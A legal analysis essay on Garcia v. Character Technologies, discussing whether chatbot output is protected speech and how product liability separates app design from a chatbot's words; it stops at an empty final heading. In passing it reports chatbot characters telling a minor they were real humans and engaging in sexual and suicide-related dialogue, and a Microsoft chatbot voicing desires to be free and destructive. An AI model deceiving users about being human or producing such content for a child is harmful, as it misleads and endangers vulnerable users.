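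Volokh and colleagues argue that if free speech exists to help citizens govern themselves and seek the truth, it must protect listeners as well as speakers. They point to speakers whose own rights are doubtful or absent. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on Americans' right to receive propaganda from a foreign government. Courts have said that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a ban on reading Aristotle or Galileo would plainly raise a First Amendment problem. A hypothetical state law against AI output that criticises the government, they argue, would deprive people of arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not the AI itself has rights.

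Karl Mannheim and Jeffery Atik had argued that the right to hear covers only communications that humans generate. Volokh and colleagues reply that the right rests on the value of the words to the listener, which does not depend on their origin. Larry Lessig had argued that having an audience is not enough to make speech protected, citing a 2011 decision that upheld a ban on election spending by certain noncitizens. Volokh and colleagues reply that the decision reflects special rules about foreigners taking part in government and leaves *Lamont* intact.

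The precedents establish that a reader's right can survive when the speaker has no free-speech rights, but they do not quite establish that it can survive without a speaker. A person wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and meant something by it, and the same is true of Aristotle's works. Garcia's lawyers made this point, arguing that "without a person as a speaker, this argument falls short".

Dobson Santiago (2026) calls this the obvious objection in *The Listener's First Amendment*. He answers that the results in the earlier cases never depended on the speaker having a claim, and that a person reads, believes or doubts a chatbot's words just as she would anyone else's. But he accepts that a right to receive requires something worth receiving, so a court would still have to ask whether the output meant something to the person reading it.

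Even that test may be too generous. People find meaning in the shapes of clouds, an example that Volokh and colleagues take from the law professor Dan Burk, and nobody thinks a cloud is speech. They answer that companies design and train AI models to produce text that humans understand. This is a good answer, but it relies on what the company did, so the argument from listeners' rights still depends partly on who is speaking.

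Other doubts concern the consequences of protecting AI output. *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) warns that protection could be dire for lawmaking as members of Congress propose safety rules for generative AI. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado that filed a brief supporting Garcia, argues that protection would keep courts and legislatures from dealing with harms specific to LLMs.

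Dobson Santiago favours the theory but shares some of this worry. Almost any rule about a product that produces words will change what somebody reads. If every such rule had to survive demanding First Amendment review, he writes, Garcia would lose, and so would every plaintiff after her. He would therefore limit the right to output that communicates ideas or information and exclude how a system is built, though he admits the two are often hard to separate in a chatbot.

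The listener theory is strongest when a state bans criticism of itself. It is weaker for a private conversation between an app and a 14-year-old, which has less to do with self-government or the search for truth, although the First Amendment also protects entertainment. A court could accept the theory and still find that the First Amendment permits Garcia's claims.

### Why the defendants still lost the motion

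Third-party standing determines only who may make an argument. The beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* could have been allowed to assert young men's rights and still lost on whether Oklahoma had treated them unfairly. The court could therefore consistently let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech while declining to hold that its chatbot's output is speech.

Judge Conway wrote that the defendants still had to show that Garcia's suit affected the users' First Amendment rights. To do that, they had to convince her that the chatbot's output was protected speech, because otherwise the users had no free-speech right for the company to assert.

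The defendants had hoped that relying on users' right to receive the chatbot's words would keep the identity of the speaker out of the case, but it did not. When Judge Conway considered the output, she looked for guidance in a Supreme Court justice's remarks about whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an AI tool removes posts from a website. Another AEI article objects that the case concerned users' right to receive the chatbot's words, not a company's right to make editorial decisions. The objection has force because Judge Conway had accepted the defendants' theory about users' rights but then tested it with a question about speakers.

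## Whether a language model's words are speech

After letting the defendants rely on their users' rights, Judge Conway spent about five of the order's 49 pages on whether the chatbot's output is speech. Her reasoning for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida comes down to seven steps:

1. Users have a right to receive the output only if it is speech, so the defendants must convince the court that it is.
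2. The defendants call the output "pure speech", but they do not explain why words strung together by an LLM are speech.
3. Comparing the chatbot to video games and social media is not enough. What matters is how it resembles them.
4. Speech is expressive, which means that it communicates an idea or message. This is true of words as well as of symbolic acts.
5. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has questioned whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to an LLM.
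6. At this stage, the chatbot's output looks more like the case Barrett had doubts about than like a program that carries out a person's choice.
7. The law is unsettled and the case is young, so the court is not prepared to hold that the output is speech.

### Whether it matters that no person wrote the words

The defendants started from the phrase "speech is speech", which the federal appeals court that covers Florida had used in two cases about what professionals may say. *Wollschlaeger v. Governor of Florida* (2017) concerned doctors who ask patients about guns, and *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020) concerned therapists who try to change a minor's sexual orientation. In each case a government had tried to treat talk as professional conduct, which it could regulate more freely. But nobody doubted that doctors and therapists speak, so neither decision helps much in determining whether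 sentences that no person composed are speech.

Critics objected to Judge Conway's remark about words "strung together by an LLM". FIRE answered that there is hardly a clearer example of speech than arranging words into intelligible messages. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) calls it "wacky" to question whether words strung together are speech, but this omits "by an LLM", the part of the phrase Conway was asking about.

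FIRE also complained that Judge Conway had presumed the output was not expressive, which raises a better question about who has the burden of proof. In *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), which involved demonstrators who wanted to sleep in Washington parks, the Supreme Court said that people who claim an act is expressive must show that the First Amendment applies to it. People who publish sentences do not normally have to show this. Putting the burden on Character Technologies makes sense only if a sentence's origin can take it outside the normal rule. Judge Conway did not cite *Clark* or discuss the burden of proof.

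*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that origin does matter. Atkinson and colleagues say that cloth or paint becomes speech when a person uses it to convey something. In *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), the Supreme Court protected the black armbands that students wore to school to protest against the Vietnam War, but scraps of black cloth in a garment factory are not speech, and neither is paint accidentally spilled on paper. They also count computer code, which several courts have protected, and player-piano rolls as speech, because someone intended the result. An LLM's developers do not intend any particular reply and cannot know in advance what it will be.

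Unlike scraps and spilled paint, a chatbot's reply contains sentences that a reader can agree with, dispute or learn from. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) distinguishes posts, images and reviews, which express ideas, from car alarms and GPS directions, which only help with a task. Atkinson and colleagues also use alarms to argue that conveying information is not enough to make something speech. The example supports Mei's test better than one based on human intention, because the maker of a smoke alarm does intend it to signal smoke. If human intention were the only test, a smoke alarm would have a stronger claim to be speech than an LLM's essay on abortion.

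Atkinson and colleagues also list things they say generative AI cannot do, such as make significant innovations. That list is now outdated, but their legal argument doesn't depend on it, because even a brilliant machine could produce sentences that no person meant.

According to FIRE, a holding that output is not speech would also clash with what other courts have done. It cites a 2024 ruling that blocked a California law on deceptive AI-made videos of election candidates. But people make and post such videos, and Atkinson and colleagues accept that the First Amendment protects what a person does with output. FIRE also cites defamation suits that several people have brought against AI companies over what chatbots wrote about them. This example is harder to answer, because defamation requires a false statement of fact, and it is hard to see how output can contain a statement if it is not speech.

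Dan Burk, whom Atkinson and colleagues quote, accepts that an LLM is not a speaker under tort law either. A less drastic answer is that First Amendment law and tort law could define "speaker" differently. Defamation law protects reputations, which suffer when readers believe a sentence, however it was produced.

### How a chatbot resembles a video game

The defendants compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, and chatting with them to talking with people on social media. The Supreme Court has protected both media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The justices reasoned that games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. *Moody v. NetChoice*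 (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms moderate posts. The justices explained that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, but that a company that hosts speech without expressing anything itself cannot object on First Amendment grounds.

Judge Conway concluded from these cases that a medium is protected because of a particular feature, so a defendant has to show that a new medium shares it. She cited *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), in which a federal judge in Connecticut treated video games as speech only if they convey information or evoke emotion as films and books do, which excludes games that are just digital pinball.

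Her critics think the likeness is obvious. In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), Clay Calvert points out that a chatbot character has the devices *Brown* lists, including dialogue. FIRE calls the contrast between "whether" and "how" artificial but still answers the "how" question. It argues that users talk with characters to advance a story they are helping to make, as video game players do, and that courts have treated such interactivity as a mark of expression. FIRE compares Sewell's chats to choose-your-own-adventure fan fiction based on *Game of Thrones*, or to a conversation with an actor dressed as one of its characters.

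Garcia's own allegations support the comparison. She alleged that Sewell felt he had fallen in love with the Daenerys character, so its words evoked emotion and look like speech under the test in *Wilson*.

The best reply is that nobody in *Brown* disputed who was communicating. California had conceded that video games qualify for First Amendment protection, and people had written the games. FIRE's comparisons have the same weakness, since fan fiction has an author and an actor in costume decides what to say. Calvert answers in his AEI article that algorithms, such as "if-then" rules, have long controlled how game characters respond. But such rules usually select lines that somebody wrote.

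It was harsh to fault the defendants for not developing their comparison between chatbots and games, since most readers can complete it themselves. But completing it exposes the difference that troubled Judge Conway, which is that a chatbot's dialogue is produced differently from a game's, even though the user's experience is similar.

### Whether speech requires a human intention

Garcia took her requirement of human intention from the expressive conduct test, which courts use to decide when an act, rather than words, communicates enough to deserve protection. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a student had hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court considered two things:

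- whether he intended to convey a particular message
- whether people who saw the flag were likely to understand it

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court applied the same test to a man who had burned a flag at a political demonstration.

Garcia argued that the chatbot's words failed this test. Her brief, quoted by Law360, objected to extending protection from "expressions of human volition" to a system whose workings people often cannot examine, let alone control. She said the output was just "probabilistic computations". According to Bomboy, the company replied that its characters produce "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for an intended message.

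Judge Conway agreed with the company that the intent requirement belongs to the test for conduct. But courts use that test to decide whether an act is communicative enough to resemble speech, so she reasoned that speech itself is communicative. She required expression, though not a clear message, since speech can be open to interpretation.

The cases Judge Conway cited for this support her less than they appear to. In *Holloman v. Harland* (2004), a student in Alabama had silently raised his fist during the Pledge of Allegiance. The appeals court said it did not matter whether this was pure speech or expressive conduct, because it applied the same test to school restrictions on either. But the court was discussing when a school may restrict expression, while Judge Conway was deciding what counts as expression at all. The court also considered whether a reasonable person would see some sort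 of message in the act, which helps the company because it shifts attention from the speaker to the audience. Judge Conway quoted a concurring judge in a school-uniform case, who wrote that pure speech has never required a particular message. The company was arguing something close to that.

Calling speech "expressive" can mean either that the text conveys an idea to a reader or that a person is expressing something through it. A chatbot's replies easily meet the first definition but may not meet the second. Judge Conway's general statements, such as "Speech communicates ideas", fit the first, and FIRE quotes that one against her. The weakest point in her argument is that she then asked whether a human being had made a choice, without explaining why the question had changed.

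Several scholars would supply the missing reason:

- Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, whom Atkinson and colleagues quote, note that the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", and argue that only humans can be free.
- Peter Salib argues in *AI outputs are not protected speech* that when an AI system produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating.
- Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, would draw the line at whether a speaker knows what he is saying when he says it, which they support with definitions of speech from dictionaries of the founding era.

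Requiring certainty may exclude too much. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes ELIZA, an early chatbot whose rules the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote. If a user mentioned "my mother", for example, ELIZA asked about other family members. It often repeated the user's own words, so Weizenbaum could not have known everything it would say. A strict certainty rule would deny protection to those replies even though a person designed their patterns. A defender of the rule could answer that knowing the patterns is enough, but then a court would have to decide how much an LLM's developers must know.

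TLPC also pointed out that copyright law does not protect works that no human created, and urged Judge Conway to read the First Amendment the same way. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* asks whether the Copyright Office's approach could guide courts on text that autonomous AI systems produce. The analogy is useful for determining how much a person contributed, but it does not show that speech requires a human author. For example, nobody can copyright a bare fact, but a law against publishing facts would clearly raise a free-speech problem.

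EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology say that protection depends on the listener's right to the information, whether or not the information is inherently "expressive", which would avoid the search for an author. Figueroa (2026), in *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, reports a related point from Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones, that the threshold legal question is whether there is speech, not whether there is a speaker. This fits the wording of the First Amendment, but people also find meaning in clouds, which are not speech. Burk thinks readers must supply essentially all the meaning in an LLM's text because no author has supplied any.

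Branum (2026), of the Center for Democracy and Technology, raises a more practical objection to tests based on human authorship in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* Readers can rarely tell from a text who or what wrote it. Suppose a campaign volunteer tells an automated agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running for weeks, during which it drafts and publishes a new post. It is unclear whether the post is the volunteer's speech, and AI-detection software cannot settle the question. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was not accurate enough. Branum fears that governments and platforms would instead make people prove that they are human and so give up their anonymity.

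The difficulty of telling who contributed what is a good reason to be wary of a rule for the whole internet. Branum accepts that a court may be able to work this out in a single lawsuit. The difficulty mattered less in Garcia's case, because nobody disputed that an LLM had generated the replies she complained about.

### Justice Barrett's question

Barrett agreed with the majority in *Moody* but wrote separately about how platforms use algorithms. If a platform's staff decide to exclude posts that support a certain position and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the algorithm only carries out their expressive choice. But the owners might instead "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it to remove "hateful" content. If an LLM then determines what is hateful, Barrett asked, has a human being with First Amendment rights chosen not to express a particular view?

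Judge Conway called this "instructive" and wrote that Character.AI's output appeared closer to the case of the AI tool. She gave no further explanation.

FIRE objected that Barrett wrote only for herself, discussed facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" be different. This is all true, and her remarks did not bind Judge Conway. But Barrett was less isolated than FIRE suggests. In the same case, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, asked whether decisions by AI algorithms are as expressive as decisions by people, and the majority said it was not dealing with feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A trial judge looking for hints from the Supreme Court had some reason to take the doubt seriously.

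Calvert's objection in his AEI article is more substantial. Barrett was writing about the moderation of other people's posts, but Character.AI produces new text. This difference can help either side. Removing a post is an act that reveals the platform's views only if someone there made a choice, while a chatbot's reply is made of words that a reader can understand without knowing anything about the company. But a platform that instructs a tool to remove hateful posts has at least specified which kind of message to suppress, while a company that releases a general-purpose chatbot may have given no instruction about the subject of a conversation.

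The objection also weakens one of the main arguments for protecting output. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) relies on *Moody* to argue that AI companies exercise editorial control when they train their models and build guardrails. If *Moody* is about curating other people's posts, and so casts no doubt on protection for chatbot output, it also gives that protection less support.

FIRE's main answer to Barrett's question is that nobody simply hands control to an LLM, because people train and tune it until it behaves as they want. FIRE compares this to *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Supreme Court let parade organisers exclude a group because the choice of marchers affects the parade's message. In FIRE's view, a chatbot's replies are also expressive because training choices affect them. FIRE also cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*,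 in which a federal judge in Illinois wrote in April 2025 that the First Amendment applies to algorithms that generate "words and images its human creators intended".

The word "intended" limits how far *Angelilli* helps, because the dispute is about whether anyone intended an LLM's particular words. *Hurley* is a closer fit, since the Court protected the parade's organisers even though they had not been very selective. But each group in the parade consisted of people with something to say. A company that tunes an LLM influences millions of future replies without seeing any of them, and nobody else writes them either.

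FIRE made a stronger argument when it quoted Garcia's complaint, whose factual allegations Judge Conway had to accept. Garcia alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a company that has given up control. A company can control a character without choosing each of its sentences, but Judge Conway should have discussed the allegation before deciding which of Barrett's two cases the chatbot resembled.

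### Who chose the message in three conversations

To see why human choice matters, suppose a character who runs a tavern in an imaginary kingdom tells a visitor that the king is a thief.

In an ordinary video game, a writer typed the tavern keeper's line and a programmer set the conditions under which it appears. The player decides whether to approach the tavern keeper, but the writer chose the message. The same is true if the game picks at random from ten lines, because the writer chose all ten. Sunstein gives a similar example, which Atkinson and colleagues report but find far-fetched. He says the First Amendment would probably stop a government from making a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, answer "yes" to questions about a viewpoint the government favours. The toy's answers come up by chance, but people wrote all of them beforehand.

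Suppose a user of Character.AI creates the tavern keeper. She writes the greeting herself, "The king is a thief", and adds sample dialogue full of complaints about taxes. If the character later tells a visitor in new words that the king robs the poor, the user chose the point and the LLM supplied the wording. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology consider output like this primarily the user's expression, as when someone asks a chatbot for a poem about trees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise treats the LLM as a tool and its text as an amplified form of human speech. Judge Conway had less reason to see it that way, because she had to accept Garcia's allegation that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

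Finally, suppose that the creator wrote only "a cheerful tavern keeper," the visitor asks for soup, and the reply mentions that the king is a thief. Neither the creator nor the visitor asked for politics, and nobody at the company knew that the kingdom existed. Training had made the sentence fairly probable, and the software happened to pick it. Another attempt might have produced a remark about the soup. Barrett's doubt applies most strongly here because nobody chose the message.

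EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology argue that a user's messages can supply the human choice behind a chatbot's output. They describe a journalist whose prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to produce messages about secret desires to be free and destructive. He was astonished because he hadn't noticed that he was in effect asking it to play along. The groups say that the output reflected his desire to create speech with a particular meaning. This stretches the idea of choice a long way, because a person who doesn't know he has given an instruction has caused the reply but has hardly chosen its content.

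Real conversations mix these situations. Some of Sewell's chats were labelled "edited", and an edited reply is partly the editor's writing. A court might have to treat different replies differently, and writers on both sides allow for this. Atkinson and colleagues think that almost none of the output of large general-purpose models is protected, but they accept that a developer who directs a model to produce a particular output may be speaking. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, claims protection for "many" chatbot outputs, not all.

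### Facts that could have changed the answer

If human choice is the test, the result depends on how Character Technologies built and ran its app. Companies often give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives along with the conversation. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology cite reports that X's chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. They say this happened because programmers had told it to emphasise the subject. Those replies carried a message that particular people had chosen. The two groups also imagine a company that tells its human reviewers to give high ratings to replies critical of abortion. The company would have decided what view the chatbot should promote, even though the reviewers wrote none of the replies.

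Filters are more ambiguous. If a company writes a standard refusal that appears whenever a user raises a certain topic, the refusal is the company's own words. A company that blocks a few words says much less about the text its filter lets through. Atkinson and colleagues warn that if a trivial filter were enough, any company could turn all of its output into speech by adding one.

The table lists evidence that could have mattered in Garcia's case.

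| Subject | Evidence of a human choice of message | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff selected texts to give the characters a certain outlook | Staff collected as much text as they could |
| Tuning | Reviewers rewarded replies that took a certain view | Reviewers rewarded replies that were fluent or kept users chatting |
| System prompt | It told the characters what to say on the subject | It told them only to stay in character |
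| Filters | The company wrote the reply that appeared | The filter let the reply through unchanged |
| Character definition | The creator's text contained the point | The point appeared nowhere in it |
| Editing | The user rewrote the reply | Nobody changed it |

Judge Conway had little of this evidence beyond Garcia's allegations about the characters' human mannerisms. Proof that staff had deliberately made the characters romantic with children would have supported the claim that the output was expression, but it would also have helped Garcia show that the company was at fault.

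### Whether the question could wait

Judge Conway ended the passage by citing *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, a March 2025 decision by another judge in her district in a suit against a hospital group. That judge had found that there was no binding authority on a disputed legal issue and that the courts that had considered it were split, and had declined to dismiss the plaintiff's allegations while the case was "in its infancy".

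The citation explains why Judge Conway left the question open, but it is weak support. A ruling by one trial judge does not bind another. The situations also differed, because in *W.W.* other courts had considered the issue and disagreed, while hardly any court had considered whether chatbot output is speech. And the Supreme Court said in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989) that a judge should dismiss a claim that fails as a matter of law even if the legal question is close, so uncertainty about the law does not by itself justify waiting.

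FIRE argued that this was a question of "pure, abstract law" that needed no evidence. But TLPC had told Judge Conway before the ruling that First Amendment issues require a factual inquiry and that dismissal without one would be premature. Federal appeals courts have also warned against dismissing novel claims before the facts are established.

Which side is right depends on the legal test. If readers' interests are enough to make output speech, Judge Conway could have decided the question in May 2025 without knowing how the company tuned its model. She needed evidence if a human being must have chosen the message. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted an appeals court to rule at once, but their brief shows why evidence would matter under the second test. They wrote that chatbot output "can involve human expressive choice", and gave pages of examples in which whether it does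 depends on what particular developers and users did.

Judge Conway borrowed a question from Barrett but left both the test and the answer open. Lyons writes that the court "punted". That is a fair complaint about the test, which she could have announced then and applied after discovery. It is less fair to blame her for not applying a test to evidence she did not have.

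## Separating the app's design from the chatbot's words

Right after leaving the speech question open, Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether Character.AI is a product under tort law. She allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over how the company built the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed (order, pp. 32–36). If that distinction works, a court can decide much of a case like this one without settling whether a chatbot's output is speech.

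### Why it matters whether an app is a product

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* gives the example of a shopper who can sue a soda maker after a bottle explodes as she puts it in the fridge. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* finds the reason for it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a California decision that put the cost of injuries on manufacturers because the injured people are "powerless to protect themselves". The rule is harsh on manufacturers, and courts apply it only to products.

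Florida has no ready definition of "product." Its Supreme Court follows section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges use as a guide. The section lists examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. A newer edition covers tangible goods, as well as things like electricity when people sell and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Judge Conway noted that Florida's highest court considers the purpose of strict liability, and what other states have done, before extending it. But in both of her examples, the court extended it to new groups of people (injured bystanders, and businesses that lease out products), so they gave her little help with software.

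The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service. They added, as Calvert reported, that product liability law does not apply to "intangible content and ideas". On ideas they had strong support, and Judge Conway cited three cases in which families had blamed entertainment for a death:

- In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.
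- In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide.
- In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls whom a 14-year-old had shot dead at a Kentucky school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites.

All three families lost, and *Watters* closely resembles Garcia's case. In *James*, the appeals court explained that judges separate the container from the ideas in it. A reader poisoned by a book's ink can sue over a defective product, but product law gives him no claim if the book's argument persuades him to hurt himself.

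### From a distracted driver to a chatbot

To apply this to software, Judge Conway relied on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 decision by a state trial judge in Palm Beach County. A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit Theresa Brookes in a pedestrian crossing. According to RDCY's *Landmark Order Issued in Lyft Litigation*, an account by her lawyers, Brookes argued that Lyft's app was defective because it got drivers into the habit of checking it constantly. Judge Jamie Goodman reasoned that the medium delivering an app's information is a product, though the information itself is not. He found that Brookes's claim arose from the app and not from any idea in it.

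RDCY thought the ruling had national implications for ride-hailing apps. *Florida Court Says 2020 Law Gives ‘Very Broad’ Liability Immunity* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that an appeals court read a state statute to shield Lyft from many suits connected with its drivers, so the ruling's practical effect in Florida may be small. That immunity does not depend on whether an app is a product.

The words on the driver's screen did not matter in *Brookes*. The driver would still have looked down if the app had shown football scores with the same insistent alerts. Character.AI is different because if the Daenerys character had been an algebra tutor, the app would still have failed to check ages, but Sewell probably would not have been harmed.

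The federal social media litigation in California was a closer match. Hundreds of plaintiffs had sued Meta and other companies over platforms they called addictive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists the features they challenged, including endless scrolling, push notifications and the lack of age checks and parental controls. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered the alleged defects one by one instead of deciding whether a whole platform is a product. She asked whether each defect resembled a feature of a physical object or an idea, and compared parental controls, for example, to the locks on medicine bottles.

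Other judges have looked at the whole platform and reached the opposite result. A month earlier, a California state judge had ruled that social media sites are not products, according to the law firm Benesch. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that trial courts are still inconsistent because no higher court has guided them.

Chambers reads *Garcia* as applying the same reasoning to a chatbot. Judge Conway did separate the app's design from the chatbot's words, and she cited a recommendation to treat the dating app Grindr in the same way. But design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social media feed, because the LLM that writes the replies is a large part of what the company built.

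### The line Judge Conway drew

Judge Conway divided Garcia's allegations into complaints about content and complaints about design. The content complaints included the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. The design complaints included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She accepted that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

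The remark about what was "only possible" is too broad on its own. A book can persuade a reader only because somebody printed it, and if that were enough for liability, the mother in *Watters* would have won. The limit in the next sentence keeps the ruling consistent with the older cases. Together, the two sentences mean that a character's words may be part of how a defect led to the death, but cannot themselves be the defect.

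The Center for Humane Technology welcomed the order as recognising that AI systems can be products and that their design "can be tied directly" to real-world harm. It did not mention that the order treated Character.AI as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it.

The limit comes from Florida tort law, not the First Amendment, so even if a court held that output is not speech, Garcia still could not have used strict liability to recover for a character's ideas. If a court held that output is speech, a claim over missing age checks would not obviously penalise that speech. The speech question therefore matters less for the product claims. Its importance for the negligence and consumer protection claims is unchanged, because Judge Conway applied the limit only to product liability.

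A few pages after declining to call the output speech, the judge treated what the characters wrote as "ideas or expressions", and she had also written that speech communicates ideas. A defence lawyer could have pointed to this tension later in the case. The best answer, and I think the one most judges would give, is that a court can class a sentence as an expression when deciding what counts as goods without deciding whether anyone was expressing anything.

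### Sorting Garcia's allegations

Judge Conway gave examples but no test. Her reasoning suggests two questions to ask about any alleged defect:

1. Is the complaint about something built into the app for conversations in general, whatever their subject?
2. Could the company have fixed it without changing what the characters write?

A claim is about the app's design if the answer to both questions is yes, and about the chatbot's words if both answers are no. The second question resembles the reasoning in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In that case, the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. In a passage that Chambers quotes, the federal appeals court wrote that the duty to design a reasonably safe product is "fully independent" of a company's role in publishing other people's content.

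| Allegation | Built in for conversations in general? | Fixable without changing the words? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age check | Yes | Yes | Design |
| No reporting tool | Yes | Yes | Design |
| "Typing" dots | Yes | Yes | Design |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Yes | Yes, for users who leave the filter off | Mostly design |
| "Uhm", "Heh" and stuttering | Yes, by Garcia's account | No | Hard |
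| Characters insisting they are real | Yes, for many characters | Partly, with a notice beside the chat | Hard |
| Training on sexual and toxic text | Yes | No | Hard |
| Sexual dialogue | No | No | Words |
| Remarks about suicide | No | No | Words |

Even a clear design claim can become a claim about content if the plaintiff frames it badly. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, the plaintiffs complained about what happened after they reported videos to the platforms. A federal judge in California dismissed their product claims in February 2025. In a passage Benesch quotes, she found that they were objecting to the companies' decisions about which videos to remove, not to "the functionality of the reporting tool itself". She dismissed their next attempt too, in her *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. By this reasoning, Garcia could sue over Character.AI's lack of a report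 button, but not over an employee's decision to leave a character online after reading a report.

A filter for indecent content raises a similar problem. Users who don't switch the filter on can still see all the dialogue, so failing to offer one is a design fault. But someone has to decide what is indecent, and a lawsuit over how the company decided that would be about content.

The allegation about training data is harder to classify. Garcia said the company had trained its LLM on data sets known for toxic and sexually explicit material. Choosing the data is an engineering decision made before any conversation takes place. But the only reason to call the data defective is the kind of words the LLM would learn to produce.

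Sexual dialogue and remarks about suicide count as the chatbot's words, though a plaintiff can sometimes point to a related design fault. Garcia told the senators that the platform had no mechanism to protect Sewell or notify an adult. A system that showed a helpline number when a user mentioned suicide would respond to what the user typed and could leave the character's reply unchanged. A ban on characters discussing suicide would restrict the replies themselves and would also stop a user from acting out *Romeo and Juliet*.

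### Why a human-like manner falls on both sides

The typing dots are easy to classify as design because the company could remove them without changing the chatbot's words. "Uhm" and "Heh" are part of the text itself, but Judge Conway still treated human mannerisms as design. She did the same elsewhere in the order. In her ruling on Google, she identified the defect Garcia alleged as the LLM's human-like nature, and in the consumer-protection ruling she referred to the defendants' "anthropomorphic design decisions".

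There is a good argument for separating the app's design from the chatbot's words. Garcia alleged that the company programmed the chatbot's mannerisms and that they served to hold users' attention without making the app more useful. The harm she described also does not depend on the chatbot expressing any particular idea, since Sewell could have read too much into a conversation about almost anything.

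But hesitation is also part of what a character communicates. A novelist who writes "Uhm" before a confession shows the reader that the speaker is nervous. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court protected a man's right to wear a jacket bearing an obscenity about the military draft. It reasoned that a state could not remove the offensive word without changing his message, because people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning. Whether that reasoning covers an LLM depends on whether its output counts as speech when no person chose the words.

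Evidence from the company could have helped here. If engineers had written a rule that inserted hesitations into every character's replies, the hesitations would look much like the typing dots, whereas a stutter that came from a creator's request for a shy character would be part of the role.

The characters' claims to be real are similar. A Daenerys character that claims to be Daenerys is playing a part, but one that tells a child a human being is typing has dropped the story. The company could display a permanent notice beside the chat without changing either statement, so a claim that it failed to do so concerns the app's design. The notice might not work, though, if the character kept contradicting it.

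### Whether design claims are content claims under another name

Goldman calls the distinction between the app's design and the chatbot's words "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is part of the developer's own expression. He points to *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal judge thought that calling the game platform Roblox "addictive" was just another way of saying its interactive features made it engaging.

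Garcia's own brief gives this objection some support. According to Law360, she argued that the issue went beyond the sexual material and the encouragement of suicide to the defendants' design of a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, "would do these things". On that account, the design was bad because of the words the chatbot would produce. Even an age check is necessary only if the app contains something unsuitable for children.

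The best reply is that a safeguard can be missing even when something else does the harm. If a child drowns in an unfenced swimming pool, a lawsuit over the missing fence does not ask the owner to drain the pool. Garcia proposed seven safer designs:

- restricting the app to adults
- requiring a paid subscription as a way of keeping children out
- warnings inside the app
- easy reporting tools
- parental controls
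- default settings that protect young users
- removing the human-like features

Only the last would clearly require the characters to write differently. Under the others, an adult could still read every idea the app offered before.

That reply has limits. Restricting an app to adults keeps a 14-year-old from every idea on it, and minors have free-speech rights too. Judge Conway excluded "expressions" as well as ideas, so a company could object to a fix that preserved a character's point but changed how the character made it. The reply works for age checks and typing dots, but not well for "Uhm" or the training data, where Goldman has the better argument.

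He goes too far on age checks. He wrote that, until courts say otherwise, the First Amendment categorically prohibits the government from requiring them online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. A month after the order, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The decision rejected a categorical prohibition, but it did not show that a court could require age checks on a general role-playing app, because the Texas law covers only sites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors.

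### What Garcia would have had to prove

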